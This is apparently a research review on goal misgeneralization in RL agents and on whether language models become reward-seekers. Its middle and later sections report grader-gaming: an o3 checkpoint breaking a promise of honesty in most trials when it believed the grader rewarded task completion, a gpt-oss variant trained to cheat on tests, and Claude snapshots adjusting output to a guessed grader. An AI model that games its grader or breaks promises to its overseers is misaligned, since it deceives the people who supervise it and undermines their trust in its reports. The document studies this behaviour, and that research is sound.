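Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels largely corrected the CoinRun agents, but Langosco and colleagues had more difficulty with agents in a maze. These agents trained with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and in tests they went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made the region larger. To their surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still took the agent close to the cheese, so the mistake probably hurt its performance only slightly.

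Different parts of one agent can also learn different proxies. A CoinRun agent has a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return and helps train the policy. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. This suggests that the policy had not simply copied the goal implied by the critic's predictions.

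*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested much smaller proportions of levels that separate the true goal from a proxy, ranging from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents in a cheese maze kept pursuing the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. These results and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that there is no general threshold.

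The paper's explanation is that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and a proxy fails on 1% of levels, pursuing it lowers the average return by at most 0.01, and training may stop before it removes such a small loss. The researchers therefore tried methods that look for levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels come up more often in training. In the corner maze, all of these methods worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals.

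The methods did not work everywhere. In a task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret from the best return the agent had achieved so far. The agent rarely did well on the levels that mattered, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, the same method avoided the proxy at every nonzero proportion they tested. This is a good reason to concentrate training on situations where a proxy fails, but doing so requires a way to recognise those situations and a correct reward in them.

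### A proxy as a stage of learning

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of the corner task to track how proxies appeared and disappeared during training. Their agent moved around an open 11-by-11 grid. In a proportion α of episodes the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top left corner. They tried α from 0.4 to 0.7, so the proxy failed much more often than in the previous experiments.

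Training typically went through three stages:

- The agent moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
- It headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on a shortest path.
- It went directly to the cheese.

The agent stayed in each of the first two stages for a long time, then changed quite suddenly. In one run with α = 0.6, it was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates. Stopping training then would have left a competent agent with the wrong goal, but longer training fixed the problem.

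The corner stage appeared only for some combinations of α and the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, every run went straight from the first stage to the third. Whether an agent learns an intermediate proxy therefore depends on training details as well as on how often the proxy coincides with the goal.

Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Their theory describes an idealised learner that prefers policies with low values of

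nG + λ log n

where n is the number of episodes it has seen, G is the policy's average regret, and λ measures the policy's complexity. While n is small, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. As n grows, regret matters more. The average estimates of λ were about 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages, so complexity rose as regret fell, as the theory predicts.

The formula also suggests why a proxy that rarely fails lasts longer. Moving from the second stage to the third adds about 203 to λ. If the move reduced regret by 0.1 per episode, the idealised learner would switch after about 20,000 episodes. If it reduced regret by only 0.01, the learner would switch after about 250,000. These figures illustrate the formula and don't predict real training times, because nobody has worked out how closely ordinary training follows this ideal.

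In a follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained 105 agents with α = 0.6. Only 35.2% had reached the third stage after 5,000 updates, but 91.4% had by the end of training, at about 16,000. The researchers then removed from training a few starting positions in which the cheese was right beside the corner and the agent started along the adjoining edge, so that moving up or left would bring it to the corner and narrowly miss the cheese. Without these positions, only 67.0% of agents reached the third stage. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner made no significant difference. At most 22 of the 14,520 possible starting positions were involved, so a few near misses may do more than many ordinary failures to make agents abandon a proxy.

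### Whether the proxy stage leaves a trace

An agent's network might still contain some remnant of a proxy the agent has stopped pursuing. Elliott and colleagues could look for such a remnant because, under another setting, 79 of their agents went through the corner stage and 25 skipped it, but all of them ended up going to the cheese.

The researchers measured how sensitive parts of each network were to changes in the mix of starting positions. The two groups differed at the end of training, but agents that had spent time in the corner stage had also reached the third stage later, so they had less time to adapt to it. When the researchers compared the agents 6,000 updates after each had entered the third stage, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

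Elliott and colleagues also tested how hard it was to make an agent turn the wrong way by altering the activity inside its network. Moves towards the corner were harder to disrupt in agents that had skipped the corner-seeking stage than in agents that had been through it. A remnant of corner-seeking should have had the opposite effect. They found no separate lasting trace of the proxy, though they can't rule out one that their measurements missed or that training quickly erased.

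This is consistent with Brown and Young's results. In the corner task, the old behaviour kept losing reward and training replaced it, whereas in the two-stage mazes it usually lost no reward, so there was nothing to correct. I think this difference explains more than the choice of network or the length of training, but no experiment here varies it directly. To measure how much conflict is needed to remove an old value, one could train Brown and Young's agents on a second goal while placing the first in a varying share of the mazes as an unrewarded distraction.

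### When an agent avoids what used to work

An earlier reward can also leave an agent choosing an option too rarely. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) studied agents that play a card game whose rules change. One card originally worked alone, and an agent took it at three of every four opportunities. After an update, the card needed a partner, and the agent quickly lost its preference for it. The researchers later restored the original rule, but after another 400 to 500 million decisions, the preference had returned to only about half its former level.

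The agent learns only from the options it tries. It finds out that the card is bad by taking it, but once it avoids the card, it gets little evidence that the card has become good again. The update changed the dynamics, not the reward weights, but the same thing could happen if a feature lost its reward for a while and then regained it. An observer might mistake the agent's reluctance for a lasting dislike when it comes from a lack of recent experience.

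The agents also had trouble with combinations. They recognised when the conditions for using a card were met, but didn't take the earlier step that would create them. An agent with only policy 1 has the same problem at S. It can evaluate "up" at J, but has no reason to go there.

Other experiments measure how quickly an agent adapts. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), simulated two-legged runners trained for a million steps to run forwards before the reward switched to running backwards. Agents recovered faster with a training method that keeps more of the network's units active, although agents trained without it performed similarly later on. Running forwards directly conflicts with the new reward, so this test can show how long the old behaviour takes to disappear, but not whether the agent would return to it in another situation.

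Earlier rewards can affect the speed of later learning. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a language model whose rewards depended on their answers with copies whose rewards did not. The first group learned a later task faster, while the second learned it about as fast as copies that had received no reward training. The copies' answers before the new task did not reveal this difference. The effects of earlier rewards may therefore stay hidden until a model's training changes again, even if those effects are a readiness to learn and not a goal.

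## Reward-seeking as a strategy that fits every grader

The agents in Brown and Young's mazes trained on one or two goals, but a language model trains on a far wider mix. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software engineering, terminal commands, mathematics and science, competitive programming, web search, office work and general tool use, with more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Some of these environments reward passing a test suite, while others have no test suite to pass. If agents tend to keep the features that their rewards share, it matters whether rewards this different have anything in common.

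One thing they have in common is a grader, meaning the process that scores each attempt. Here are three environments with the features that earn reward in each:

| Environment | Passes the tests | Supports claims with sources | Gets the right number | Matches what the grader credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Research reports | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

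The numbers are reward weights. The weights in the first three columns change from row to row, while the weight in the last column is always 1 because that column is the reward itself. The hypothesis is that a model trained on enough environments will come to pursue the last column, which would make it reward-seeking.

Describing this behavior in terms of features is an interpretation, since developers don't train language models with explicit successor features or give them a list φ or the weights w. The last column is also an unusual feature because a model has to infer what a grader will credit from clues such as the wording of the prompt or a test file in the project, whereas an agent can see a cross in an image. The model resembles an agent that infers hidden reward weights from its input and then acts on them. A helpful assistant similarly infers what the user wants from a request.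 The reward-seeking model infers the grader's preferences instead, but the two act alike as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

In CoinRun, designers could separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin, so that training discouraged agents from simply heading for the end. Adding environments can't separate "what the grader credits" from the reward in this way, because the two are equal by definition. When the grader makes a mistake, its verdict differs from what the designers intended, but the reward still goes to the model that followed the grader. Training on these mistakes therefore reinforces following the grader over doing what the designers intended.

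Other features may be nearly as common. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a sandbox in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, so completing it earns reward whatever else the agent did. A model trained in many such sandboxes might learn to finish tasks by any means without representing a grader, so ruthless task completion alone is not evidence of reward-seeking.

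### A toy model of when reward-seeking wins

A model could in principle memorise a good action for every training environment without ever representing reward. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, presents a toy model of when training should instead produce a reward-seeker. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning.

The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, reward-seeking or not. Let p be the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, u the average reward of those attempts, and v the average reward of the others. The expected reward in an environment is

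R = pu + (1 − p)v

The essay calls u the reward-seeking skill. It calls v the local skill because v comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to the next. The difference u − v is the skill gap.

Training raises p when the gap is positive. It also improves both skills, at speeds that the essay calls their learnabilities, and each skill improves faster when more of the attempts use it. Either skill can reach the highest possible reward, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage. Progress in one environment also carries over to others. The essay assumes that these transfers add up, that training covers all the environments in parallel, and that improving one skill doesn't improve the other.

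Suppose there is one environment and p starts very small. Reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher reward than local habits and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win if both start with the same reward and the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough. Otherwise, local habits reach full reward first, the reward gap closes, and p stops rising while it is still low.

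N identical environments give the same equations as one environment with faster learning, so the effect of adding environments depends on which kind of learning speeds up most. If the reward-seeking skill transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, adding environments always favours reward-seeking. If the reward-seeking skill transfers about as well as the habit of reasoning about reward, adding environments favours reward-seeking only when it already earns more reward or its skill is already very quick to learn.

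The essay's main result concerns the critical diversity, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. A lower starting rate raises the critical diversity, but enough environments can make up for a very low rate. The boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the critical diversity by roughly the same factor.

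A calculation simpler than the essay's own shows how such a line can arise. Training can only reinforce reward-seeking in attempts where it occurs. While p is small, an ordinary policy-gradient update, which makes higher-scoring attempts more likely, raises p at a rate proportional to p²(u − v). Suppose reward-seeking transfers fully between N environments, which makes the rate N times as high. Suppose too that local skills don't transfer, and that the gap stays constant until they close it at time τ. Starting from p, reward-seeking becomes common at about time 1/(Np(u − v)), so it wins if

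N > 1/(p(u − v)τ)

With a gap of 0.2 and τ = 500, a starting rate of 0.1% requires more than 10 environments, and a starting rate of 0.01% requires more than 100. Here, a tenfold drop in the starting rate always requires ten times as many environments, but that factor could differ under the essay's assumptions.

The essay also simulates environments that differ from one another, representing each as a point in an abstract space where learning transfers better between closer points. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments and three ways of scattering the points, the boundary had the same general shape, provided that reward-seeking earned more on average and transferred no worse than local skills. Only the slopes of the boundaries are informative. Their positions mean little because the simulations rescale distances to keep the numbers manageable.

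*Physics of RL* calls several of these assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the division of attempts into two kinds. Commenters raised further problems. For instance, arithmetic also transfers across many environments, so generality alone doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary competence. Reasoning about the grader also takes effort. If such reasoning only works by drawing on the local skill, it adds effort without adding reward, and nothing in training favours it. The essay mentions a variant in which reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skill, but local attempts don't benefit from reward-seeking. Reward-seeking wins more easily in that variant, but the essay doesn't account for the effort of the extra reasoning.

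The toy model also allows a single habit to spread to every environment, which doesn't always happen in training. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can route different problems to different strategies that were already in the pretraining data. A model that can distinguish its environments may keep a separate strategy for each, like the conditional policy described earlier. Whether it does presumably depends on the skill gap, or how much a shared strategy earns compared with the specialised ones.

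The essay proposes testing its model on small language models with a known skill gap and an artificially high starting rate of reward-seeking. Researchers could train these on single environments, measure the transfer to others, and check whether training on several at once lets reward-seeking become dominant from a lower starting rate.

### How a trait spreads without causing reward

In the toy model, reward-seeking spreads because it earns more reward. A habit can also spread because it happens to occur in the same answers as something else that earns more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes both cases with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology.

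Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let T be the average score over the model's answers. One training step changes the probability of each answer. Let ω be the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The average of the trait after the step is the old average of ωs, and ω itself averages 1, so the change in T is

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

where E averages over answers before the step and Cov is the covariance. The trait becomes more common if the answers that gain probability tend to be the ones that show it. The reward doesn't have to mention the trait. For a trait measured inside the network, the score of the same answer can change as the network changes, and the full equation has a second term, E[ωΔs], for that.

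If each answer either has the trait or doesn't, the covariance simplifies to

ΔT = q(1 − q) × (ω₁ − ω₀)

where q is the share of answers with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average ratios for answers with and without it. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention the grader, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.18 on average and that of the rest by 0.98. The share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, to 11.8%. With the same difference in ratios and a starting share of 0.1%, the rise would be only 0.02 percentage points. A trait that never occurs can't spread at all.

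Soubki and colleagues first checked this on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the actions, and the researchers varied the correlation between that quality and an unrewarded trait. The reward rule stayed the same, but the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

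They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Across runs, the suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A model guessing among four options earns more reward by following suggestions that are right more than a quarter of the time, so training can reinforce deference even though the reward doesn't measure it.

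To measure deference, Soubki and colleagues gave the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They recorded how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when someone had suggested it. They tracked this over 100 updates, with three runs per setting. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

That match is better evidence for their sampling method than for a theory of training. The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it has to hold for any update. Calculating ω also requires the probabilities after the update, so the equation can account for a change only once it has happened. The covariance also doesn't show whether a trait causes high scores or only accompanies them. If a model's answers mention the grader more often as training goes on, the mentions may be helping it score well, or they may occur in long, careful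 answers that would score well anyway.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it and quantifies each one. The team aims to replace verbal arguments about which traits training favours with quantities that researchers can compare and test. They verified the decomposition on several training pipelines and on models of different sizes.

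Apollo Research predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The simplified calculation above is consistent with this. If a fixed number of attempts covers ten times as many environments, each local skill gets a tenth of the practice and takes ten times as long to close the gap, while every attempt still trains a strategy that transfers everywhere. The prediction depends on each strategy's share of the practice, so it doesn't require the total amount of training to grow.

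The prediction covers any strategy that transfers, including following the user's intentions. It gives a reason to expect varied training to produce some general strategy, but not reward-seeking in particular.

### Instilling opposite beliefs about the grader

When a grader rewards what developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intent is indistinguishable from one that follows the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made the intent and the reward differ. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They measure it by changing those beliefs and observing how much the behaviour changes.

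The experiment starts with two copies of the same model, each trained on a large set of invented documents written like ordinary pretraining text. One set might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then do the same coding task, and the result is how much more the first copy uses list comprehensions than the second. This difference is positive if each copy writes in the style it associates with the grader, negative if each follows the users, and zero if the documents change nothing.

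The researchers could have put the preferences in the prompt, but a model might disbelieve an odd claim there, such as company leadership requiring loops, or recognise the conflict as a test. In one of their examples, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Training on documents is meant to make the belief part of the model's background knowledge.

The researchers used several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run trained only capabilities, with no safety training. They tested three features of coding style: list comprehensions, double quotation marks, and defensive code that guards against unlikely errors. They ran 14 coding evaluations and measured each difference in behaviour using about 1,800 samples.

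The researchers measured differences in log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is how often the model uses a style. On average across the 14 evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader over users or developers, and did so more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the difference stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

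In a second, higher-stakes test, the model had explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
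|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The difference in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The choice was often explicit in the late checkpoint's written reasoning, which sometimes included the conflict before the decision to follow the grader.

The 9% is the most informative number in the table. Before this extra training, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, which could have reflected the ruthless task completion that a simple sandbox scorer rewards. But a model with a fixed weight on finishing tasks would have kept breaking promises whatever it believed about the grader. Once this model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though the leadership in that condition preferred task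 completion. A large part of its behaviour therefore depended on what it believed about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One version, which they had not produced themselves, had been trained to reward-hack by cheating on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the reward-hacking one. This is a useful check on the method, because a model that has practised cheating its grader ought to be sensitive to the grader's preference.

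### Other explanations for the o3 results

Both sets of documents are about honesty and promises, and so much exposure to these topics could make any model behave more honestly. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is why both sets pushed promise-breaking well below its original rate on the early checkpoint. This effect makes the individual rates harder to interpret, but it shouldn't produce a difference between the two copies, since both sets discuss honesty.

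The late checkpoint might also simply be better at learning from documents or acting on what it has learned. If so, its sensitivity to every authority should have grown. The flat results for pairs without a grader are evidence against this, although they come from the coding-style tests, where the stakes were trivial.

The model may instead be using the grader's preferences as information about the task. A student may read a mark scheme to work out what a vague question means, even if marks aren't all they care about. This could explain much of the coding-style result, since the request doesn't specify whether to use a loop. It fits the promise test less well, because the model knew what it had promised and, from the documents, what the leadership wanted.

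If a model notices that it is in a test and gives the answer it expects evaluators to like, the measured difference will be too small. The model is then seeking reward from the real evaluator and ignoring the invented one. This error grows as models get better at recognising tests, so a low score is weaker evidence against reward-seeking when it comes from a very capable model than from a less capable one.

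Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect reward-seeking. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of these actions came without any stated reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite examples of reasoning about graders from other developers' models. Anthropic reported that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their output to fit.

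It is less clear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, on a different model and training run, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result. But it does mean this kind of training isn't enough by itself to produce a measurable increase.

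The toy model allows for both outcomes. Olmo's training may have been too narrow, its starting rate of reward-seeking too low, or its local skills quick enough to close the gap. This flexibility is a weakness until someone measures these quantities in both models, because the toy model would fit almost any pair of results.

### What makes the shared strategy good or bad

Varied training can also spread behaviour that developers want. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits, including truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, report that this produced broad improvements on several benchmarks of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

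OpenAI did not publish details of its environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each, about 51,000 attempts in total. The model improved on beneficial traits in domains outside the training set and on alignment benchmarks. It also became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

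Truthfulness now has a positive weight in every environment, so it has the same advantage as "what the grader credits". It doesn't displace that feature, which still has a weight of 1 everywhere. A truthful model would do well on these benchmarks, and so would a model that has learned that graders reward truthfulness. Testing in new domains doesn't distinguish the two, because those benchmarks have graders too. Resistance to harmful characters is slightly better evidence because it shows that the behaviour survives some pressure, but a reward-seeker would also have reason to resist if it expected to be graded.

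Højmark and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Training against bad behaviour might only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings, without changing its preferences. They cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A more direct test would be to instil opposite beliefs about the grader in a model that has been through beneficial-trait training. If the model stayed truthful when it believed that graders reward deception, it would have to be truthful for some reason beyond getting a high score.

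Grader accuracy also matters. If the grader always rewards what the designers intend, both strategies earn the same. When the grader rewards a cheat, the reward-seeker scores higher, which gives it the positive skill gap it needs in the toy model to spread from a low starting rate. Better graders remove that gap, but they don't remove an existing reward-seeking habit, because it still earns full marks. Asking for the shortcut in the prompt, as suggested earlier for coding tasks, also helps, but Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still generalise in undesirable ways.

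When two strategies earn the same reward, the one the model uses more often at the start of training can win out. In a simple policy-gradient update, the boost to a strategy is proportional to how often the model uses it, multiplied by how much more it earns than average. A strategy that appears in 10% of attempts gets 100 times the boost of an equally rewarding one that appears in 0.1%, so the lead grows. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this rich-get-richer dynamics. It focuses on the model just before heavy reinforcement learning begins, after pretraining and any training on example answers. If the model already tends to act on what the user wants, training may strengthen that tendency before reward-seeking becomes common.

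The same argument applies to exploration, meaning what the model tries during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the reward function evaluates only the motivations the model tries. The paper uses "motivations" to mean high-level internal features that shape many actions across environments, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings. A developer who can't write a reward that distinguishes an honest solution from a grader-pleasing one might still be able to influence which of them the model tries.

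Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between training that targets actions and training that targets motivations. High reward makes the model better at the rewarded behaviour and strengthens whichever motivation produced it, at the expense of others that could have been active in the same setting. Two training runs can therefore reward the same actions but strengthen different motivations. Puria adds that the effects of interventions aimed at motivations are currently hard to predict.

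The discussion under *Physics of RL* describes a reward-seeker that, when no grader is present, tries to predict what a good grader would reward. Such a model might act much as its developers would like. Højmark and colleagues are more worried about a model that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It would have no reason to keep satisfying graders that can no longer affect it. Their measure can't distinguish these models, because both follow the grader whenever they believe one is present.

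## Whether learned goals are stored as weights on features

Training o3 on documents about its grader changed what the model pursued, but that training could have altered parameters anywhere in the network, so the result doesn't show how the model stores its goal. In an agent built with successor features, a designer can overwrite the reward weights w without changing the successor features ψ. A network not designed this way might still develop a similar separation during training.

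### What would count as evidence

A goal code of this kind would be a small set of numbers inside the network. Changing those numbers should shift the agent's behaviour to match the new weights, including weights it never trained on, without changing its skills or its knowledge of the world.

The last condition is demanding. Suppose an agent is at J, where "up" yields features (0, 1), "middle" yields (0.7, 0.7) and "down" yields (0.8, 0). If an experimenter fixes the first weight at 1 and raises the second from zero, the agent should choose "down" at first, switch to "middle" at about 0.14, and switch to "up" at about 2.33. Doubling both weights should not change its choice. If strengthening an edit only makes "up" more likely, and the agent never switches to "middle", then the edit is promoting an action directly rather than changing the weights.

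A good linear description of behaviour is weaker evidence. Brown and Young predicted most of their maze agents' choices with 10 numbers, but those numbers summarise the choices and need not exist anywhere in the network. They could describe equally well the choices of an agent that stores a separate preference for each of the 276 pairs of objects. But to make that agent value red less, an experimenter would have to rewrite its preferences for all 108 pairs in which exactly one object is red. An agent can also store w as a plain list of weights and still behave in ways that no weighted sum describes, because the slope of the best achievable return changes wherever the best policy changes.

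Reading a quantity from a network's activity isn't enough either, because the network may carry information that it doesn't use. The experimenter has to change the activity and see what the agent does.

### Reward models with a set of weights for each person

Some systems have the separation by design. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, build a reward model in which everyone shares the features and each person has their own weights. The reward that person h assigns to answer y to prompt x is

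r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

and the probability that they prefer y to another answer y′ is

σ(r_h(x, y) − r_h(x, y′))

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability. Suppose the features are brevity and formality, and one answer is a unit briefer and a unit less formal than the other. Someone with weights (2, 0.5) prefers it with probability σ(1.5), or about 82%. Someone with weights (0.5, 2) prefers it with probability 18%. A reward model that averages over the two of them would rate the answers equally, and so would serve neither.

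Training fits the features and the raters' weights together, using only pairs of answers that the raters have ranked. For a new person, the system freezes the features and fits that person's weights by logistic regression, which has a single best solution and needs few examples.

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters so that they could control the amount of disagreement. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each property. The model had to learn its own features without access to this list. With 32 features and 10 ranked pairs from each of 500 new raters, it predicted their choices about 70% of the time.

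For comparison, the researchers took an ordinary reward model, trained without data on which rater made each ranking, and refitted its last layer to each new rater. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Its features apparently left out the ways in which the raters differed, much as a network that learns features from similar rewards has no feature for what a later reward depends on. Splitting a model into features and weights is therefore of little use unless the features were learned from data in which the weights varied. In the researchers' theoretical bound, too, some error remains when the number of raters is fixed, however many examples each one provides. For a fixed total number of examples, the bound is lowest when each example comes from a separately drawn rater.

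The researchers also used the fitted weights to choose among up to 40 ready-made answers to each prompt. The new raters preferred the personalised choice to the ordinary model's choice more often as the number of candidates grew. This satisfies the criteria in a simple way, because changing w changes which answer is chosen without changing the models that wrote the answers.

The simulated raters' preferences were exact weighted sums, which suits the method. In a more realistic test, existing reward models served as the raters, and the personalised model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. These results show that a feature-and-weight code can work for human preferences, but not that a network would adopt one if it weren't imposed.

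### Language models that take the weights in the prompt

A language model can also receive the weights as text. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained a Llama model with 11 weightings of two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The objectives were either humour and helpfulness or harmlessness and helpfulness. Separate reward models scored the answers. For both pairs, raising the weight on an objective always shifted the balance of the scores towards it.

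The model also handled weightings absent from training, with no obvious loss of quality. He and colleagues state that this tests interpolation, because the training weights included both extremes. It doesn't test how the model would behave with a negative weight or a new objective.

A perfect ordering is weak evidence of how the model works inside. Rewarded Soups, an earlier method, trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights. It also ordered its answers perfectly for humour and helpfulness, and nearly perfectly for the other pair. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) describes another method, which keeps several models and combines their next-word predictions according to the weights. Both systems follow the weights, although each of their models was trained for a single objective.

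The numbers in He and colleagues' prompts act as both weights and targets. Part of the training objective is the sum of the rewards weighted by these numbers, and another part penalises the model when its average scores differ too much from them. A prompt with 0.7 for humour therefore also sets a target of 0.7 for the humour score.

The difference shows in a small task where an agent can fish or gather wood. If each activity yields a fixed amount per hour, the best policy for nearly any weights is to spend every hour on whichever is worth more. Agents trained on the weighted sum alone tended to let one objective dominate. The agent built by He and colleagues instead collected fish and wood roughly in the proportions it was given. A user may want this behaviour, but an agent that maximised φ·w would not produce it.

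Models also need training to follow the weights. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained language models on prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and varied how they sampled the percentages. Sampling mostly near-even splits worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same sampling reduced the model's answers to a narrow range of trade-offs, and sampling closer to the extremes restored the range.

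Their solution is an adversary that keeps shifting the sampling towards the weightings on which the current model performs worst. On most of their tasks, the resulting model had the best set of trade-offs among the methods they compared, and its advantage was largest on weightings that fixed sampling had covered poorly. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate model for each weighting.

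These models may behave poorly at a new weighting because they have no separate goal code or because their policy has had little practice at that weighting, and these experiments don't separate the two explanations. Universal successor features, for example, have an explicit goal code, w, and still do badly at values of w they rarely practised.

### Changing the activity of a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze without designing a goal code into them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters that had trained with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it instead of the top right corner.

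In about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, against 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the number of steps. If the agent compared accurate discounted returns, its choice would depend on the number of steps and not on a straight-line distance measured through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

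They then looked about halfway through the network, at a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of the channels, activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in a different maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in another place in the different maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value was often enough to send the agent to the matching part of the maze.

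This is a striking degree of control, and the agent could still navigate the maze. But the 11 channels mainly encode where the cheese is, so editing them is like moving the cheese. It changes the agent's information about the world without changing how much the agent values cheese. A change of weight would affect how far the agent would go out of its way to reach the cheese, while leaving its apparent location the same.

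Another of their interventions comes closer to changing a weight. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, though, whereas raising a weight should make the agent more eager. The signal may already have been at its maximum, but they also found that subtracting the vector was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, which suggests the edit removed a perceived feature rather than lowering its weight.

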